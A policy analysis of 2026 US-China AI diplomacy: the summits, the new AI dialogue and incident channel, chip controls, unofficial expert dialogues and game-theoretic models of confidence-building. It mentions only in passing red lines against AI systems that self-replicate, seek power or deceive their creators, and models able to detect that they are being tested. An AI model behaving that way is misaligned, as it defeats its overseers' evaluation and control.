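After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent named the planned AI talks as one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with trade and investment, and said the talks could start within four to eight weeks. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government issued no parallel statement, which the Asia Society analysis takes as an early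 sign that it was less prepared for the talks.

The two sides also described the subject differently. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check the brakes before setting off, language that could cover almost any risk.

The talks began eighteen weeks after the summit rather than four to eight. In the meantime, Trump gave US officials more to discuss by signing an executive order in June that set up voluntary reviews of the most advanced models before their release. By early September, however, his administration had not published the criteria.

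It was also unclear who would speak for China. MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that it would be Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who oversees the party bodies for national security and the internet. A person briefed on the preparations gave the Reuters journalist Laurie Chen two other names, He Lifeng, who leads the trade negotiations with the United States, and Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates policy on technology, AI and chips (*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026). Cai would have brought the political authority of the party leadership, and Ding a direct connection to the ministries that fund and build AI. Beijing chose He, which added AI to the trade agenda.

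The United States wanted to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. It also planned to complain about distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a more expensive one. In June Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model in this way.

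Chinese officials repeatedly told American officials that the talks were important, and regarded them as a major result for the coming leaders' summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Laurie Chen that the Chinese side also doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York on 20 September. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and has only one sentence on AI. Four days after the meeting, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said it had been the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and had included the "first dialogue" on AI under that mechanism (第一财经, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry had also called the Geneva meeting the first of an intergovernmental dialogue. The new talks therefore started over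 under a different ministry, with no agreed record from 2024 to build on.

Xinhua named three participants, none of whom runs an agency that tests AI. Technical staff may well have attended, but neither government named any in its public account.

### The two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit followed on 23–25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the American announcement, and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese announcement as a list, with AI seventh, between cooperation against drugs and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

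| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

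The White House and Xinhua accounts describe the dialogue's purpose in such similar sentences that officials probably agreed on the wording, but they did not settle on a shared term for the technology. According to the White House, the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention any such agreement. Because Washington now uses its term for all AI, the difference probably does not change what the dialogue covers, and it allowed each government to announce the dialogue at home in its own vocabulary.

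The small difference in dates could matter, because an October meeting would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese wording, which requires November. A Treasury spokesperson had said earlier that the two sides might meet in October. Yonhap took the American sentence as a reference to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a news flash from the same day, calls the November meeting the "next round", which implies that Beijing counted the New York talks as the first.

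Neither announcement specified the dialogue's leader, participating agencies, agenda or schedule beyond the next exchange. They gave equally little detail about the incident channel, though *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had focused on it in the talks before the summit. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

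The White House soon set a limit on where the talks could lead. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

### Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) also reports that AI would be a focus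 of consultations in Shenzhen. A week after the speech, two days before the presidents met, the November talks were still due and nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about Iran, energy shipments, trade and American farmers. According to the Chinese readout in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". EconoTimes pointed out that the Chinese account does not describe any agreed safety mechanism.

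The main American account came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The White House promoted a Fox News interview in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a fact sheet on Shenzhen like the one from September.

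There is also no public record, in English or Chinese, of a separate exchange between experts in November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or postponed the exchange. But the two governments most likely counted the presidents' meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue and Yonhap had expected the same in September. If so, they kept their promise only formally, because an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and fentanyl would have left almost no time to compare how the two countries test their models.

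Trump and Xi were not far apart on bilateral cooperation, because Xi was asking for coordination between their two countries and Trump was willing to cooperate with China. News reports nonetheless contrasted Xi's call for coordination with Trump's rejection of global AI rules on the day of the meeting.

The two governments disagree more about rules for everyone else. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, while Kratsios rejects any "globalist scheme of control". But China has been flexible even on this issue. Around the start of September, it signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement among G20 members that discourages rules written specifically for AI.

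The difference helps explain why Washington prefers bilateral talks, where it can discuss AI risks with its main rival without accepting a role for the UN. Beijing has reason to want more than bilateral talks. According to the Asia Society analysis, it will probably steer AI governance towards the UN and organisations that China leads, which will affect what its officials want from any bilateral dialogue.

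### AI in the trade channel

The Treasury has never had a major role in AI policy, and it became involved in AI largely because of Bessent. Trump had put him in charge of the trade negotiations with China, which led to the AI dialogue, and Bessent had long been interested in the technology.

The trade channel's advantage is regular contact. The Geneva channel lapsed after one meeting, but the trade teams had held eight rounds of consultations by September 2026. A new Board of Trade, which manages tariff reductions on goods that neither country considers sensitive, held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November. Officials who meet this often can raise a new AI problem at the next session without waiting for a summit to authorise it. Bessent and He also have direct access to their presidents, which the diplomats in Geneva mostly lacked.

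But these officials do not have much technical knowledge, and they have little authority over those who do. The largest group of people in Washington who test advanced models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. Its position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the executive order into effect.

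China has no equivalent agency for CAISI to meet. The nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, some of which test models. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make an official meeting awkward. China's Commerce and Foreign Ministries can send negotiators but cannot direct the armed forces, the security services or the planning agency.

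MacCarthy and Schonander recommend matching whatever political rank Beijing sends and adding qualified experts from the main US agencies. The Asia Society analysis points to a less obvious group, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Neither government wants that knowledge to spread, so the analysis suggests that these weapons might be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange. According to the analysis, cyber is much more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the dispute over distillation. The US proposals in September nevertheless started with cyberattacks.

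Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions on one subject for concessions on another, so there is a risk that AI will become something to bargain over. If Chinese officials especially want the dialogue, American officials may be tempted to demand concessions in return, and either side could suspend it in a dispute over tariffs. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. There is no public evidence so far that either government has offered or withheld a step on AI safety to get something else.

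A less dramatic risk is that easier topics crowd out AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng in Shenzhen that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy. By November the working group on farm trade was due to hold its first meeting soon, while the AI dialogue had no published date.

### Chip controls

Neither the Chinese list of September outcomes nor the American passage on AI mentions export controls. Several experts want to keep the subject out of the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would handle chips in a separate forum. McGuire, who wants tighter controls so that the United States keeps the largest possible lead, also wants the dialogue to be "narrowly focused on AI safety issues". He argues that the two countries could still cooperate on safety even if export controls escalated.

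The Trump administration tested this claim three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for US licences to buy such chips, because Washington sees a higher risk that these countries will divert them to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the measure is an interim final rule that greatly increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

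The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release. Bessent was therefore preparing to discuss AI cooperation while his own department was tightening the controls. He had also disagreed publicly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played down their differences after the trip. Even if chips were off the agenda, the Chinese delegation knew from Commerce's statement that Bessent was responsible for both policies.

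The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the presidents' meeting, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI but said the two sides were in communication about the meeting (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Xi then called for closer coordination on AI risks. After the trip, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese companies were ordering few of them, and that the government had curtailed remote access.

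McGuire's claim held up in one sense, because the presidents met and both spoke in favour of cooperation on AI. But that is easy for a president to say, whereas an exchange between experts would have required each government to reveal something about its own testing. There is no record of such an exchange, and no evidence that the chip rule prevented one. The Shenzhen meeting therefore supports only the weaker claim that tighter controls need not stop leaders from talking.

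The proposed separation also suits Washington better than Beijing. An American official can treat chips as a national security issue and model testing as a safety issue. But TC260's risk framework includes foreign export controls, so a Chinese official who raises chips in a safety dialogue may still be talking about safety. Washington made a similar connection in September when it wanted distillation on the agenda, although distillation is mainly a dispute over intellectual property and the US lead.

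### What the talks should be for

American experts disagree about what a successful dialogue would produce. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose approach MacCarthy and Schonander adopt, wants "parallel" discussions and actions. Each government would explain how it tests new models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it uses, then adopt any of the other's methods it found useful. Neither would make its precautions depend on what the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure.

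Parallel action does not require verification, because neither side has promised the other anything. A government that tests its models for help with bioweapons protects its own citizens even if its rival does not. The approach is weaker when a precaution would make a country lose its lead, because exchanging best practices will not persuade a government to delay a valuable model if it believes its rival will release one next month.

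Triolo proposes going further, with a crisis mechanism and red lines for cyber operations, military escalation, biosecurity, model theft and use by third parties. Setting red lines in advance would make warnings easier to interpret, because each side would know which acts the other considered intolerable. The two governments would also have to agree on definitions, which is hardest for model theft. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of it, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a red line that treated ordinary distillation as a hostile act.

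McGuire's approach, which would limit both countries' AI, is the only one of the three that could slow the race if both governments wanted to. It would also require the most trust or inspection, and neither government has shown much interest in it. Trump does not want new guardrails, and shortly before the New York talks, a blog with ties to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on advanced AI must apply equally to Chinese and American models. An agreement that used the American lead to win larger concessions from Beijing would not meet that condition.

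The agenda Bessent described in November is closest to Sheehan's model, though its incident channel is a small part of Triolo's. The format of the talks does not fit this agenda well, because comparing methods for testing models is a job for engineers, and the officials publicly known to have discussed AI are presidents and trade negotiators.

Chinese scholars, who do not speak for their government, also mostly want something modest. In May, Xiao Qian called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects on which the two countries clearly share a risk. Her list includes technical exchanges on safety evaluation and work on common terminology, which resemble Sheehan's proposals. She also recommends joint or parallel exercises in which officials would rehearse an AI emergency. Such an exercise could reveal, before a real crisis, that the two governments' appointed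 contacts had no authority to act.

Her colleague at Tsinghua, Sun Chenghao, takes a view closer to Triolo's. He considers mutually acceptable red lines essential and would build them on the 2024 nuclear statement. He would extend the statement to other nuclear powers and work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He regards a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic.

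Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts dialogue on specific high-risk subjects, including cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. But she warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers, and wants developing countries to take part in global governance. She also insists on reciprocity. Bessent said in May that he would start from American best practices and values. If his officials bring a finished American standard to the G20 summit in Miami for China to adopt, even a Chinese scholar who favours cooperation would probably advise Beijing to refuse it.

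## Unofficial dialogues and how they reach governments

Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholars with proposals for the official talks, belong to a research team that has discussed AI privately with a team from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. The two teams had met at least nine times before their governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, still called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides came with different expectations of the agenda.

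### How an idea travels

Organisers start by choosing people officials will listen to. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, first led the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, later took over the American team. Retired officials know what a government might accept and can still call their former colleagues.

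Participants need to be able to speak without being quoted in the press. Under the Chatham House Rule, which many private meetings use, people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, explained in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the group published nothing for the first few years. Early on, each side wrote memos for the other, and Meserole found the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. They weakened the argument that each side has reason to cut corners on safety because the other is ignorant of the dangers.

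Scenario exercises help participants move beyond their prepared positions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the American scenarios, wrote them so that either country could have caused the accident in each. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider learned from the differences what each side feared most.

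DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one such exercise from a separate US-China dialogue on military AI. In the scenario, an algorithm goes wrong and a weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land". The players quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless Green-Land had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency. The exercise led the group to draft testing guidelines, including standards for investigating an accident and for keeping the weapon out of service until its makers had fixed it.

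The American members of that group met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. Much of the reporting back is less formal. One participant, a former senior official, described it as talking to old colleagues "over a beer". Other groups address governments in writing. A dialogue on the digital economy run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) ended in a "Consensus Agreement" with recommendations to both governments.

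Officials may then use the idea or ignore it. R. David Edelman, a member of the Brookings team who once worked in government, says officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and rely on outsiders to explore the options. Because the outsiders speak only for themselves, a government can disown whatever they produce. This makes the talks possible, but a good proposal can also disappear without anyone having to reject it.

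### Where the path breaks

Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government than American ones, as Soviet scientists were during the Cold War. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect this to limit what Chinese participants can say and to affect how others interpret it. An American who hears a new idea from a Chinese colleague cannot easily tell whether it is the colleague's own or a message from Beijing. A message would be valuable, but the American might report the colleague's own idea to Washington as if it came from Beijing.

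At the public Brookings event in January 2025, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one there could speak for either military, and that the United States had published its policies while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese statements. The Americans could therefore discuss documents their government had published, but a Chinese expert who went into the same detail might have revealed information that was not public.

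American participants can also lose access. A former official's contacts are less useful after a change of president, and the new team may distrust people who served the old one. Bad relations between the countries also hinder dialogue. Xiao said at the same event that each new round of sanctions made the dialogue harder to hold.

Unofficial groups, even well-connected ones, cannot authorise anything. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without that signal, a Chinese ministry has little reason to act on a proposal from a university.

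### Three dialogues

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue meets in third countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. More than 30 people attended its thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, to work on a way of ranking AI risks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 40 attended the next round, in Munich in February 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026) lists that round's subjects as the meaning of "loss of control", the misuse of AI by non-state actors, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security.

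The dialogue's main public product is a pair of glossaries, one by each team. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* appeared in August 2024, and the teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. They did not try to agree on common definitions. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the project, said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it wanted to understand why the two sides defined it differently. Understanding this helps a diplomat who has to negotiate over the phrase. However, ten new terms in about seventeen months is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

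The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, who try to persuade governments mainly through public statements. The scientists met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part in Shanghai. In Beijing the group proposed red lines against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, asked states to prepare for emergencies and fund independent research on verification. It also proposed that developers prove their systems safe. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities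 that a system did not cross the red lines.

The US-China agreements of September 2026 contain no such red lines. The scientists' less controversial ideas were discussed in a more official setting in Singapore, whose government held its second scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. The exchange produced a list of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but nobody from a US government agency. Yao and Meserole both sat on the steering committee, so people from two unofficial dialogues helped to write a document for a government. Research priorities are also easier to agree on than red lines, because they don't require any company to give up a product.

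The China-US Track 1.5 dialogue has better political access but deals much less with AI. The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, set it up in 2023 and held a second round in June 2024. About 40 people attended the third, in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists Chinese government departments among the participants, but on the American side only "strategic and business community figures". If that description is complete, only the Chinese side included government officials.

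Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026) reports that Wang, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, received the American delegates the day before. Feng's *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reports that the Americans told their hosts the two countries should guard against risks such as those from AI. But AI was listed alongside trade, healthcare and food security, and the Chinese accounts describe no specific proposal on it. *U.S.-China Relations Monthly Brief* (2026), from CGCC, a Chinese business chamber in the United States, describes the meeting as preparation for Xi's September visit. The meeting may have improved the mood, but it cannot have produced the idea of an official AI dialogue, because the presidents had already approved that in May.

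### The claim about the 2024 nuclear statement

Participants' best evidence of influence is the Biden-Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Kahl told the Brookings audience that his group had agreed on this principle before the statement, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it.

The published record supports the first part of this. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams accepted that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts therefore agreed at least seven months before the presidents did.

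But the White House had its own reasons to seek such a statement. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced in June 2023 that the administration would try to establish a global accord against letting AI authorise a nuclear strike without a human in the loop. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) cites an outside expert who said that by that November the White House wanted to raise the subject with China. Some of the influence may also have gone from the government to the unofficial dialogue, since Kahl had served in Biden's Pentagon before leading the American team.

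Unofficial work would have mattered more in Beijing. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risks and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Scholars at Tsinghua who already accepted the principle could plausibly have told Chinese officials that it was not a trap, but there is no public record of such a briefing or of its effect.

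The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) does not settle the matter. Its passage on AI begins by crediting the official dialogue and the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions. It does not mention private talks, but a government that values deniability would leave them out in any case. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* describes another series of meetings, separate from those of Brookings and Tsinghua, on AI and nuclear command. Experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States took part, and the organisers consulted those countries' disarmament ambassadors.

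The dialogue probably made the statement easier to agree on, because it showed that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle. Public documents don't show whether Xi would have agreed without the dialogue.

### Advice for organisers

Guest and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend neutral funding, a neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland, shared meals, and small working groups when the main meeting is stuck. They advise facilitators to treat the event as a joint search for the truth rather than a negotiation. They also say participants should know how little influence some of the others have, so that they do not feel betrayed when a colleague's institution acts against the views that colleague expressed.

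This advice rests partly on earlier meetings, above all the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms from 1957. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States partly because its funder, Cyrus Eaton, seemed too friendly to communism, which explains the paper's concern with neutral funding. The paper also draws on handbooks by experienced mediators, who mostly had violent conflicts within countries in mind, and on its authors' own knowledge of AI policy. They admit that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. This is sensible guidance from similar cases, but nobody has tested whether dialogues that follow it do better.

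Guest and colleagues advise that dialogues spend little time on military uses of AI, because discussing national security encourages people to think about winning. Yet military AI has been central to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which has lasted seven years. This may be because of who attends. Retired generals are used to discussing war with a rival, while machine-learning researchers might go home worried mainly about falling behind.

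*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 report from the Geneva Graduate Institute by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, examines more broadly where informal diplomacy could help. The team combined a literature review with interviews and a survey of experts, then sorted the answers by context, mechanism and outcome to identify which conditions allow which activity to produce which result. Their main case was Latin America, which they compared with the African Union.

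The experts ranked military use as the most severe catastrophic risk. They saw a lack of political priority, legal authority, technical knowledge and common interests as the main barriers to acting early. They trusted companies least, despite their technical knowledge, and academics and civil society most, despite their limited power. They considered cooperation most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared lists of risks, which do not require anyone to reveal sensitive details. The US-China incident channel fits that finding. But a survey like this shows what experts expect to work, not whether proposals from meetings become policy.

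### Leaks, elites and empty talk

Critics worry that Chinese participants will learn how to build better models. Guest and colleagues take this seriously, because knowledge about safety overlaps with knowledge about capabilities. They suggest prohibiting participants from sharing technical details and favoring conceptual subjects. The former official in the Thailand talks assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting information on the Americans, but does not mind, because the Americans are there to share information about safety.

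These replies work well for discussions of red lines or accident investigations, but less well for the exchanges Matt Sheehan now wants, on how to test a model that can detect it is being tested and how to build a secure environment to contain it. A useful answer to either question contains technical detail. Governments are better placed than private experts to take the risk of sharing it, because they can decide what to release.

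Another fair objection is that a few dozen professors and retired officials represent nobody. Ebner and colleagues want civil society and developing countries to play a larger part. Guest and colleagues also lean towards inviting third countries, partly because a wider group looks more legitimate and less like a contest between two powers. But they note that a wider group would find it harder to agree, and that most other countries with leading AI experts are US allies, which could make a Chinese team feel outnumbered. A small group seems defensible for discussing an accident between two armed forces, but it has a much weaker claim to draft rules that other countries would have to follow.

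The hardest criticism to answer is that the talks have no effect. Hass replies that progress is "very jagged", and that sudden advances follow meetings that seem to achieve nothing. That may be true, but the same could be said of almost any unproductive dialogue, so the record of a longer-running one is better evidence. American and Chinese experts began a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons in 2004, paid for almost entirely by the US Defense Department's threat reduction agency, according to the Pacific Forum (2024). *US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) reports that such groups first had to agree on basic terms. After several years they had built enough trust for substantive discussion, and Chinese officers who dealt with nuclear weapons began to attend.

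In that time the two governments never opened a dedicated official nuclear dialogue. The experts did help each side understand the other, and in 2014 IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, judged their talks worth continuing. But the private talks may also have made it easier for Beijing to put off official ones. The two governments have, however, agreed to talk about AI.

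## How talks build confidence

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how their Shenzhen assurance on human control will work. A Chinese general cannot see who or what chooses targets in an American command post, and an American general cannot see this in a Chinese one. Each also has to consider that the other government would very often have given the same assurance even if it were false.

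States use confidence-building measures to back their statements with some evidence, such as a visit by observers or a notice that later proves accurate. Bessent, quoted by Lonergan, described the aim of the September proposals as "moving from opaque to more transparency". How much transparency a government needs depends on what its rival would gain by lying.

### When talk alone is enough

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, don't bind the sender and can't be checked by the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be informative. In their first example, a job applicant knows whether her ability is high or low. She would struggle in a demanding post if it is low and be bored in an easy one if it is high. The employer also wants to avoid both mismatches, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can simply ask her.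 But if she wants the better-paid, demanding post whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her answer. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the general rule that talk carries no information when the sender always wants the same response.

Rival states usually have interests that partly overlap. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed communication in which the speaker wants to mislead the listener slightly but not badly. Suppose a government has lost control of an AI agent and has to tell its neighbour how much damage to expect. It would like to look a little less negligent than it was, but if it badly understates the danger, the neighbour will not prepare and both will suffer. An exact figure is no use, because the neighbour will adjust it upwards and the government, expecting this, will understate further. If the government can only say "minor"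 or "serious", it can still be honest, because calling serious damage minor would mislead the neighbour more than the government wants. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise their messages can be.

The game theorist Robert Aumann described a less hopeful case in 1990, which Farrell and Rabin retell. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, must each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her, Artemis has a reason to keep the promise, since 9 is better than 8. But Artemis would make the same promise if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would get 8 instead of 7 if Calliope hunted stag. Aumann concluded that Calliope should ignore the promise.

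Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would help the hunters a good deal. They also note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. That is less reassuring when the speaker is a government with a military programme to protect.

### A worked example

Two invented states, Northland and Southland, face a similar choice. Each can hold back a military AI system until its engineers have tested it properly, or race to put it into service. These are Northland's payoffs, where a higher number is better:

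| | Southland restrains | Southland races |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Northland races** | 3 | 2 |

Northland likes mutual restraint best, but it does badly if it holds back while Southland races. Let *p* be the probability that Southland restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* to Northland on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

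Suppose Northland thinks there is an even chance that Southland is trustworthy, meaning that it also prefers mutual restraint and will keep to it. An untrustworthy Southland would race whatever it promised. With *p* at 0.5, restraint is worth 2 to Northland and racing is worth 2.5, so Northland races. If Southland reasons the same way, both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 from mutual restraint. A promise from Southland does not help, because an untrustworthy Southland would also benefit from Northland's restraint and so would make the same promise.

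Northland now proposes a measure, such as advance notice of deployments with observers at the tests. Suppose trustworthy states accept such a measure 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 possible Southlands, 50 are trustworthy and 45 of these accept. Of the 50 untrustworthy ones, 15 accept. Southland's acceptance therefore raises Northland's belief that it is trustworthy from 0.5 to 45/60, or 0.75. Restraint is now worth 3 and racing 2.75, so Northland does better to wait. A refusal would have lowered the belief to 0.125, because only 5 of the 40 refusals come from trustworthy states.

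The result is fragile. If untrustworthy states accepted 45% of the time, the belief would rise only to 2/3, and Northland would have no reason to change course. The threshold also depends on how bad exploitation is. If being exploited left Northland with a payoff of -6 instead of 0, the threshold would be 8/9, well above a belief of 0.75. This is one reason a measure good enough for patrol boats may not be good enough for nuclear command systems. Southland also needs some evidence about Northland before it will show restraint, so both states have to take part.

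### What a cheat has to lose

The example depends on the gap between 90% and 30%, which exists only if an untrustworthy state loses more from the measure than an honest one. Suppose an untrustworthy Southland values racing against a restrained rival at 5. If the measure persuades Northland to show restraint, this Southland gains 3 compared with mutual racing, while an honest Southland gains only 2. If either kind of state would lose 1 by accepting the measure, both will accept it and Northland will learn nothing. If the loss is 2.5, only the untrustworthy state will accept. To tell them apart, Northland needs a measure that makes an honest state lose less than 2 and an untrustworthy one more than 3. A visit to a test range might work, because an honest state would lose some privacy but an untrustworthy one might lose its secret programme.

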